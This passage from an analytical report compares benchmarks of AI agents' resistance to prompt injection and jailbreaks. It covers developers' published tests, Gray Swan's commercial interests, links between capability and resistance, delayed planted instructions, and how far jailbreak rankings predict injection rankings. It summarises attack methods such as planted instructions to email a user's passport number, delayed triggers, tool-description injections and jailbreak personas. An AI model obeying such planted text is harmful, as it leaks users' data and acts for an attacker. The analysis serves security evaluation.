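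### Publishers and their interests

Developers choose which tests of their own models to publish. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what four of them had released by mid-2026:

| Developer and models | Published test of prompt injection | Kinds of agent task covered | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan attacks, an automated attacker and an internal browser test | Tool use, coding, computer use, browsing | Yes |
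| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Internal test with known attacks | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | AgentDojo's tasks | No |

Readers can't rank the developers from these publications. OpenAI reports a single score for known attacks, which are much easier to withstand than 100 attempts by a persistent attacker. The table also shows how reporting more can make a developer look worse. Anthropic gave results for up to 200 attempts, and Google's documents include nothing comparable to those high numbers.

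Anthropic also published the July comparison in which its own model did best, and it might have left the comparison out of the system card if Opus 5 had come last. The attacks came from Gray Swan, which limits Anthropic's influence over them but not over the decision to publish. An older Gray Swan benchmark gave a similar order, with Opus 4.5 doing better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for which The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92%. The Decoder's article uses an Anthropic chart, so it isn't a fully separate source.

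Gray Swan has competing interests. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company uses attacks from the arena to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to businesses. High attack success rates help advertise the filter, but a poor result for a customer's model could lose Gray Swan business.

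iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't obviously favour its partners. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, and its own model had the worst published result for prompt injection. Gray Swan has since added results for a version of the same model that it labels "Gray Swan Cygnet". If that version does much better, the tracker will double as an advertisement for the company's own work, and an outside test would be worth having.

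The March competition had closer ties to the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and employees of all except Amazon are among the paper's authors. The UK's AI Security Institute also took part, as did CAISI, whose parent agency, NIST, calls the work a research collaboration. Models from the named collaborators did not consistently do better than the others. Google is not named and its model came last, but Amazon's and Meta's models also did poorly, and Grok 4 did well although its developer, xAI, is not named either. Competitors also couldn't see which model they were attacking, so they couldn't go easier on a sponsor's model.

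The way attack data was shared is a more serious concern. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. They publicly released only 95 attacks, all on Qwen3 VL, and none of these worked against a closed model. Outside developers therefore had a much weaker sample to learn from than partners did, although they could ask to have their models evaluated on the full set.

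Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private so that developers can't train on them directly. But it finds the attacks for the test through its competitions, so a developer that has trained on thousands of earlier attacks from the same community still has an advantage, having practised on similar material. Some of the gap between large closed developers and the rest may therefore reflect familiarity with Gray Swan's kind of attack. A partner's model could be less resistant to attackers who use other methods than its score suggests.

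Other security companies have an interest in reporting high attack success rates for every model. Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models as office agents in *ENT-IPI Bench*, for the security company Alice. Their 147 scenarios covered seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor, another security company, promotes its *FrontierBreach* ranking as having the highest attack success rates on models from every provider. It also claims to have the only known benchmark whose attacks work on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the tracker's 2.5% unless PromptArmor made the claim before the tracker appeared.

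A commercial interest in alarming results affects the reported attack success rates more than the ranking of the models. If a company selects its hardest scenarios, all the models will do worse, but their ranking may stay the same. The ranking can change if the company searches for attacks on one model. Buyers should ask how the company found its attacks before relying on the ranking, and should give little weight to the rates themselves.

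Studies that used other attacks are the best available check on Gray Swan's results, and their findings only partly agree with them. Claude models did better than OpenAI's on DTap's legal tasks and in *HarnessSafe*'s comparison of products. In INFUSE, however, GPT-5 nano tied with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the large gap was between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.

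## Whether more capable models resist better

In INFUSE, planted instructions worked on GPT-5 about three times as often as on GPT-5 nano (26.3% compared with 8.4%), even though GPT-5 is far more capable. Greater capability could plausibly raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR). A more capable model should be better at noticing that an instruction in an email is unrelated to the user's request. But it may also follow instructions more readily, including an attacker's, and it is more likely to complete the attack once it starts.

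*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that failed because the model lacked skill. The planted text told Google's Gemini to email the user's private information to the attacker, and used the word "PLACEHOLDER" to show where the information should go. Gemini often wrote the email but left "PLACEHOLDER" in the body, so it obeyed the attacker without revealing anything. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on a later generation, Google similarly explains that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a low ASR under two kinds of attack probably because it was less capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, not because it was more resilient.

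A simple formula separates the two effects:

ASR = M × F

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of planted instructions the model accepts multiplied by the share of those attacks it finishes. Suppose a weak model accepts 60% of planted instructions and finishes 20% of those attacks, a middling model accepts 40% and finishes 70%, and a strong model accepts 10% and finishes 95%. Their ASRs are 12%, 28% and 9.5%. In this example the ASR rises with ability and then falls, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions by testing different ranges of models.

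### AgentDojo's finding in 2024

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who created AgentDojo, ran one generic attack on ten models in 629 test cases. The models that completed more of the user's tasks without an attack tended to have a higher attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues were not very surprised, because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. GPT-4o had the same trouble with a harder goal. When the attack told it to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, it often did one but never both.

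Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an exception in 2024. It completed the most user tasks of the ten models, slightly more than GPT-4o, and offered a better trade-off between usefulness and security.

The finding is now mainly of historical interest. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed 89.5% of user tasks when it wasn't under attack. A fixed attack succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, while AgentDojo's attack had succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time. The two tests didn't use identical tasks, and developers have had two years to train on AgentDojo's published attacks, so some of the improvement may be specific to those attacks. *AutoDojo*'s own attacks, which adapt to the target, succeeded 8.2% of the time even with a filter protecting the model, which was more often than the fixed attack succeeded without the filter.

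### Comparisons across developers

For the 13 models in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues compared ASR with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models tended to be harder to attack (r = −0.31), but a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if ability and susceptibility were unrelated (p = 0.3).

It is easy to read this as evidence that ability doesn't matter, but 13 models are too few to show that. For n models, a correlation reaches the 5% significance level only if its size exceeds:

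t / √(t² + n − 2)

For 13 models, the critical value of t is 2.20, so a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.55. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would miss it more often than not. The observed correlation of −0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong tendency for capable models to resist better and a mild tendency in the other direction. Reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 80 models. These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the models as independent, although seven of the 13 came from three developers.

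One unusual model can also have a large effect in so small a sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond and had the highest ASR, 8.5%, which weakens the negative correlation. Kimi K2 had a similar GPQA score but an ASR of 4.8%, so ability can't be the only influence on ASR, though it may still be one.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the 2025 competition that Zou described, concludes from similar comparisons between pairs of models that resistance has only a limited correlation with size or ability. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable ability but very different ASRs. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve proportionally. However, the paper too found a "non-negligible" negative correlation between GPQA scores and the success of replayed attacks.

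The clearest correlation between capability and security comes from b³, the benchmark of single model calls. Bazinska and colleagues compared models' vulnerability scores with an index of agentic ability, based on tests of command-line work and customer service, and found that more capable models were generally more secure. The two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were notable exceptions, ranking only 8th and 14th for security. Security showed little relation to price or to the number of parameters, which is public only for the open-weight models.

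Several differences in design could explain why b³ found a stronger relationship. It covered 34 models, and its capability index measures tasks that are closer to agent work than science questions are. It also tests a single call, so a weak model is less likely to fail halfway through an attack, and the score depends more on whether the model accepts the instruction. However, the closed models in b³ kept their providers' safeguards. If the most capable models also tended to have the most safeguards, the safeguards explain some of the correlation.

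In all three studies, more capable models tended to be harder to attack. But the exceptions are large enough that a buyer shouldn't rely on a general capability score instead of a security test.

### Within one model family

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences that complicate these studies. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the ASR rose as capability fell, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol (the most capable), 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

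Models in a family share much of their training but may receive different amounts of safety training. A developer may spend more on its flagship, or train a small model to imitate a larger one and lose some of the larger model's caution. Opus 4.5 also came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5, which gave Anthropic time to improve its training. Guo and colleagues improved GPT-5-Mini through extra training without changing its size, so unequal training alone could produce a gradient in resistance.

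Reasoning settings also complicate the Claude comparison, because Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning on and the other two models ran with it off. If reasoning helped Haiku resist attacks, its ASR would have been higher without it and the gap to Opus wider, so the difference in settings is unlikely to explain the gradient.

But b³ reverses part of it. Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model in the benchmark and did better than Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning and without. The scores of other families, all with reasoning on, give a mixed picture (lower is better):

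| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Opus 4: 0.31 | – | Sonnet 4: 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 0.28 | GPT-5 mini: 0.31 | GPT-5 nano: 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro: 0.36 | Flash: 0.50 | Flash-Lite: 0.53 |
| gpt-oss | 120b: 0.44 | – | 20b: 0.45 |

Larger models did clearly better in the GPT-5 and Gemini families, but not in the other two. Bazinska and colleagues found no significant advantage for larger models when reasoning was off, and some did worse than smaller models in the same family. The small gaps in the table are weak evidence, because the benchmark covers only ten applications and its confidence intervals don't account for the choice of applications.

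GPT-5 is more secure than GPT-5 nano in b³ but more susceptible in INFUSE, where it often treated planted instructions as part of its task. INFUSE's longer tasks also gave a less able model more chances to fail before finishing the attack. Either could explain the reversal, but the two tests also used different attacks.

### Successive versions of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google ran their attacks on successive versions of Gemini starting in early 2024, a longer record than most developers have reported for one line of models. General ability improved dramatically over that time, but resistance to planted instructions did not improve as much, and versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The researchers therefore expected more capable models to be little better at resisting such attacks unless developers also trained or prompted them to reason about the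 attacks.

When training Gemini 2.5, Google added examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues then compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using attacks that adapted to each model. The goal was to make the model send out a passport number through an email or a calendar event. Two of the attacks, TAP and Actor Critic, search for persuasive ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens that work.

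| Tool and attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but it fell much less for attacks in ordinary language than for random strings. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably worked against the training, since a model that understands language better may also be easier to persuade. Their comparison can't confirm this, because ability and training changed together. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool, perhaps partly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. That can't be the whole reason, because Beam Search failed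 completely with the calendar tool.

Shi and colleagues also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. Relying on this test alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Any study that tests new models on older attacks can make the same mistake, and because newer models are usually more capable, capability will seem to improve security. This could explain part of the correlation in b³, whose attacks came from people playing against seven models, most of them from earlier generations than the top-ranked models. Bazinska and colleagues found little sign of a related bias. Models that players had attacked directly scored about the same on average as the others, and the ranking didn't change when each model was scored without the attacks made against it. However, neither check shows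 how the newest models would have done against players who could adapt to them.

### Instructions that wait

Most planted instructions are meant to make the agent act at once. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested instructions to act only after a particular event later in the conversation. They made 896 matched pairs that shared the same goal, document and tools and differed only in the timing of the instruction. Each run lasted two turns, and an attack succeeded if the agent made the harmful tool call in either turn.

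| Model | ASR, immediate instruction | ASR, delayed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Grok 4.20 carried out delayed instructions for all nine kinds of attacker goal, and Llama 3.1 70B for seven. Szczepaniak and colleagues call these the two most capable models in the test and conclude that delayed instructions are a broader threat to strong models than to weak ones.

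The rest of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well. Qwen2.5 72B is about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but acted on only 2.1% of delayed instructions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are newer than Llama 3.1 70B, and both did better. With seven models, the order could easily reflect differences between developers rather than in ability.

The two Llama models provide a better comparison. The larger one almost never obeyed an immediate instruction, while the smaller one obeyed 13.4% of the time. With delayed instructions, the larger model had the higher attack success rate. The smaller model often acted too early, and it waited correctly and then acted in only 8.4% of all runs, compared with 26.1% for the larger one. Obeying a delayed instruction requires the model to remember a condition and recognise when it has been met, so a more capable model could plausibly be more vulnerable to this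 kind of attack. The two Qwen models showed no such difference.

Gaps in safety training could also explain the results. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, resisted all of the immediate instructions but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones. All of the successful attacks took effect in the second turn, when the planted text was already part of the conversation history. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the defences they tested had never been exposed to attacks of this kind. If so, a capable model's good record on immediate instructions may reflect how much training it received on them, and may be a poor predictor of how well it resists unfamiliar attacks.

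### Reasoning before acting

Many models can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, so researchers can change how much a model reasons while keeping most other things the same. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% worked with it, a gap of about 120 attacks.

The benefit of reasoning may be larger than it looks, because nobody had searched for attacks on the version without reasoning. But Bazinska and colleagues list Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking as separate models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

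b³ has more evidence. Reasoning made most of the models tested in both settings more secure. The exceptions were the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became more vulnerable. GPT-5 nano wrote more reasoning per request than any other model for which Bazinska and colleagues give a count, so a large amount of reasoning is no guarantee of security. They suggest that a model has to reach a certain size before reasoning helps.

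The 2025 competition found much less benefit from reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and that longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. It also notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more resistant than Gemini models that don't, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because it compares different models. The little or no gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini is consistent with b³, which found that the benefit varies from model to model.

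The effect of longer reasoning also depends on who can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that making small open models reason for longer could make them more robust, but when the intermediate steps were visible, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust. One plausible explanation is that a longer text gives the model more opportunities to write down something it should have kept private. Hiding the reasoning from outsiders avoids that particular risk, but an agent that writes its reasoning to a shared log may still face it.

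Attackers can also imitate reasoning, as they did with the fake chains of thought in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Most models there ran with reasoning off, so the researchers don't know whether the strategy would work as well on models that reason. They plan to test both settings in a later competition.

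## Whether jailbreak scores can stand in for prompt-injection scores

Someone choosing a model for an agent may find only a jailbreak score to go by. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) point out that three widely used safety benchmarks (HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM) send a chatbot one hostile prompt and grade its reply. They add that benchmarks focus more on harmful content than on security problems such as prompt injection. A jailbreak score would still be a usable substitute for a prompt-injection score if models ranked in roughly the same order on both kinds of test.

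### Jailbreaks in chat

Models differ widely in how easily a user can jailbreak them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested several for the research nonprofit FAR.AI in June and July. They broke down jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks, such as an invented persona, a request written in code, or a fictional manual with a gap for the model to fill in. They combined these blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

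The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack passed two smaller rounds of testing, Timm and colleagues tried it on all 72 requests in a domain. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals depend on the mix of attacks. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal, compared with only 63 of the 1,000 random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 and 18. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and more than $14,000 for either of the two strongest models, if one exists. None of the attacks adapted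 to the model's replies, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why we can't assume this result carries over to prompt injection. In Anthropic's July comparison, prompt injections succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because one success in 15 attempts is much easier to achieve than the success on three quarters of a domain that FAR.AI required. Individual jailbreaks may well have worked on Sol without FAR.AI counting them.

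But different protections also help on the two tests. Timm and colleagues measured the provider's defences together with the model's training, and a filter for nerve agents or malware does nothing about an instruction to mark an email as read. Even among jailbreaks, protection can be specific to a subject. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

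The order of models also depends on how long the attacker keeps talking. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with 6,986 attacks in total that ran over several turns. The table gives seven of the models, with some of the figures from reports by SC Media and SiliconANGLE (2026):

| Model | ASR, one turn | ASR, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
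| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite was among the weaker models in the single-turn test but the most resistant of all 15 in the multi-turn test. Extra turns should not make an attack harder, since the attacker could stop after the first message. The fall in Amazon's attack success rates therefore suggests that the two tests used different requests or techniques, and that these differences explain some of the change in ranking. The weakest areas in the single-turn test included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which have little to do with what an email agent might do for an attacker.

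Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn jailbreak rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, but cut Kimi K2's rate for planted instructions by only five points. Because both the models and the attacks differ, these results don't establish that reasoning helps more against jailbreaks.

In Cisco's tests, the attacker was the user, conversing with a base model without system prompts, content filters or any agent software. The tests therefore provide no evidence about what a model does with instructions in a web page. SC Media nonetheless described them as "multi-turn prompt injection attacks". Cisco's own classification of attacks adds to the confusion because it includes "direct prompt injection", in which users themselves try to override a model's instructions.

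Some rankings combine prompt-injection and jailbreak results in a way that readers can't separate. The main score in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from F5 Labs, a security vendor's research team, covers both. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, in line with FAR.AI's results. A later edition of the leaderboard ranks Grok 4.7 High third. xAI's newer model could be better at resisting jailbreaks, prompt injections or both, but the combined score can't show which.

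### Harmful requests to an agent with tools

AgentHarm is a benchmark that measures jailbreak susceptibility in agents. The user asks for something harmful that takes several steps, such as a fraud that requires looking up a victim and then sending messages. The benchmark has 440 tasks and gives agents 104 simulated tools. A tester can state the request plainly or add a jailbreak template. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o originally completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a template and 73% with one.

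The usual jailbreak score is the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets, and lower is safer. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails therefore looks almost as safe as one that refuses. The same problem, known as "security by incompetence", affects prompt-injection tests.

Li and colleagues have some of the most recent results for many models. They ran AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench to test whether the four benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which the agent reads a tool's output containing an instruction to harm the user directly or to steal data, and a fixed rule checks whether the agent obeys. ODCV-Bench has no outside attacker. It pressures an agent to meet a performance target and records how often the agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to do so.

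The figures below are rates of unsafe behaviour, so lower is safer on all four:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
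| MiniMax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

On AgentHarm, only Grok 4.20 clearly differs from the other models. Each model was tested on 50 tasks, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is equivalent to one task, and the 95% confidence intervals of the other ten models overlap heavily. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could have favoured it. Llama 4 Maverick has no result because the provider's rate limits kept interrupting the test.

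Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6% on AgentHarm, yet FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for it. This is probably because Li and colleagues, who report no jailbreak template, tested whether the model refuses open requests, while FAR.AI tested whether it still refuses disguised ones. A good AgentHarm score without a template is therefore weak evidence even about how a model responds to determined users.

### How far the rankings agree

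Li and colleagues found no agreement between the four rankings. Their overall measure, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders, and it came to 0.10 (p = 0.94). They print Kendall's tau for the last two pairs below. The other four values follow from their rounded scores:

| Pair of benchmarks | Kendall's tau | Tau if the AgentDojo column is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.24 | 0.24 |
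| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AgentDojo and InjecAgent | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench | 0.03 | 0.03 |

None of the six values is statistically significant after Li and colleagues correct for making six comparisons. The highest positive value, 0.45 for AgentHarm and InjecAgent, is the least informative because it rests on a single successful attack, against Grok 4.20. The other ten models with both scores never obeyed a planted instruction in InjecAgent. With 50 cases per model, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so the test could have missed large differences between models.

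The third column is there because the AgentDojo results may be reversed. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 100% over 250 attempts on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks plant instructions in what a tool returns. Rates were far lower in other tests of AgentDojo's own attack on GPT-4o and of planted instructions on Opus 4.6 in DTap's legal tasks. Li and colleagues calculated the rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models appear the most vulnerable.

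The paper argues that the 100% results are genuine because the models rank consistently across AgentDojo's workspaces, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the results were reversed. A reversal is suspected but not established. If it did occur, correcting it would raise Kendall's W to roughly 0.5. About half of that agreement would be due to Grok 4.20 alone, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. The tau between AgentHarm and AgentDojo would be weak either way.

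In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared rankings over a larger set of models released in 2024 and 2025 (up to 22, depending on the benchmark). Besides AgentHarm and InjecAgent, they ran a separate jailbreak test in chat, with 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak templates.

They wanted to know whether the tests agree for reasons other than general ability. So they ranked the models on each test, worked out how far a model's rank on two knowledge tests (MMLU and GPQA) would predict its place, and correlated what was left over. They used Spearman's rho:

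| Pair of tests | Models | Rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and jailbreaks, adjusted for ability | 19 | 0.72 | 0.17 to 0.97 |
| InjecAgent and jailbreaks, adjusted for ability | 21 | 0.21 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent, not adjusted | 19 | −0.33 | – |

Models that resist jailbreaks in chat also tend to do less harm for a malicious user when they have tools. This correlation is the best evidence that chat scores carry over to agents, though it isn't very surprising, since both tests score compliance with harmful requests. It is also fragile, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had been very safe, rho would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero.

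Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' resistance to jailbreaks and their resistance to planted instructions. Many models gave answers on InjecAgent that its rule couldn't score, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with only 116 valid answers out of 300. But the correlation is about the same whether those unscorable answers are counted as safe (rho = 0.20) or as successful attacks (rho = 0.18). Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to show whether its scores correlate with jailbreak resistance.

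The weak negative correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores remains when any one developer's models are removed, ranging from −0.51 to −0.23. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1 for safety, but it resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks. GPT-4.1 nano resisted the most attacks, 94%, but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm. Some of Llama's good score may come from failing at harmful tasks it had agreed to do.

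Training is another possible explanation. All six OpenAI models in the comparison resisted at least 87% of InjecAgent's attacks, while their AgentHarm scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The three Llama models resisted between 31% and 35%, with AgentHarm scores from 0.39 to 0.89. OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy could help its models resist planted text without making them more likely to refuse their own users. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with each developer's models scoring similarly on InjecAgent and varying widely on AgentHarm.

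Wang and colleagues also found that correlations across a few models can mislead. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores appeared to trade off against scores on R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise harmless transcripts as harmless (rho = −0.64). Across 18 models, there was almost no correlation (rho = 0.02). When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Li and colleagues tested only 12 models, so their individual taus deserve little weight.

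### Choosing between two models by their jailbreak scores

Suppose a buyer chooses between two models of similar ability by picking the one with the better jailbreak score. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation (rho) of 0.72 means that this model will also do better on AgentHarm about 76% of the time. With a rho of 0.21, it will do better on InjecAgent about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The interval around the 57% figure runs from 38% to 74%, so the jailbreak score could be misleading or moderately helpful. The studies have not found a useful link between jailbreak and prompt-injection scores, but they have not ruled one out.

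Grok 4.20's jailbreak score is a poor guide to how it handles prompt injection. The model was by far the least safe of those Li and colleagues tested on AgentHarm, yet it obeyed none of the immediate planted instructions in Szczepaniak and colleagues' study. It did obey delayed instructions more often than any other model in that study, as its AgentHarm result would suggest. But that match was luck, because the second most obedient model was Llama 3.1 70B, one of the safer models on AgentHarm in Wang and colleagues' study.

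Which score is more useful to a buyer depends on who might attack the agent. A public customer-service agent takes requests from strangers, so jailbreak results are directly relevant, preferably from tests that use several turns and tools. An assistant that works for one trusted employee but reads email from anyone is mainly at risk of prompt injection, and a jailbreak score is very little help in predicting that. The two risks overlap when a planted instruction asks for something a model would refuse from anybody, such as writing malware.

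## Whether the order holds when the attack or the setting changes

Li and colleagues found that benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. But benchmarks differ in their tasks, attacks and scoring, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the ranking. The cause is clearer when researchers change one thing, keep the rest of the test the same, and count rank inversions, which are pairs of models whose order reverses.

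### The same attack in a tool's output or its description

The scaffold puts a description of what each tool does and when to call it in the prompt. An agent that uses tools from outside suppliers therefore reads text written by those suppliers before it calls any tool. An attacker who controls such a tool can plant an instruction in its description or in the results it returns.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared these two injection surfaces by running 13 models on AgentDojo's four task suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace). The planted text claimed that a tool would silently corrupt its output unless the assistant first carried out another step, which was the attacker's goal. They put identical text in the tool's output in one condition and in its description in the other, and kept the user's task, the scaffold and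 the scoring rule the same.

The figures below are averages of the published results for the four suites:

| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Mistral Small | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
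| Qwen3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

The order reversed in 35 of the 78 pairs, or 44.9%. Two unrelated orders would differ on about half the pairs, so this is close to no agreement. Kendall's tau is (43 − 35) / 78, or about 0.10. Every suite had reversals, from 30 pairs in travel to 45 in workspace.

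Many of the reversals are large. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, looks much safer than GPT-4.1 when the attack is in a tool's output, but much less safe when it is in the tool's description. In 18 of the 35 reversed pairs, the two models were more than ten percentage points apart on both surfaces. Gemini 3 Flash is in ten of those 18 pairs. Without it, 24 of the remaining 66 pairs reverse and tau rises to 0.27, which is still weak agreement.

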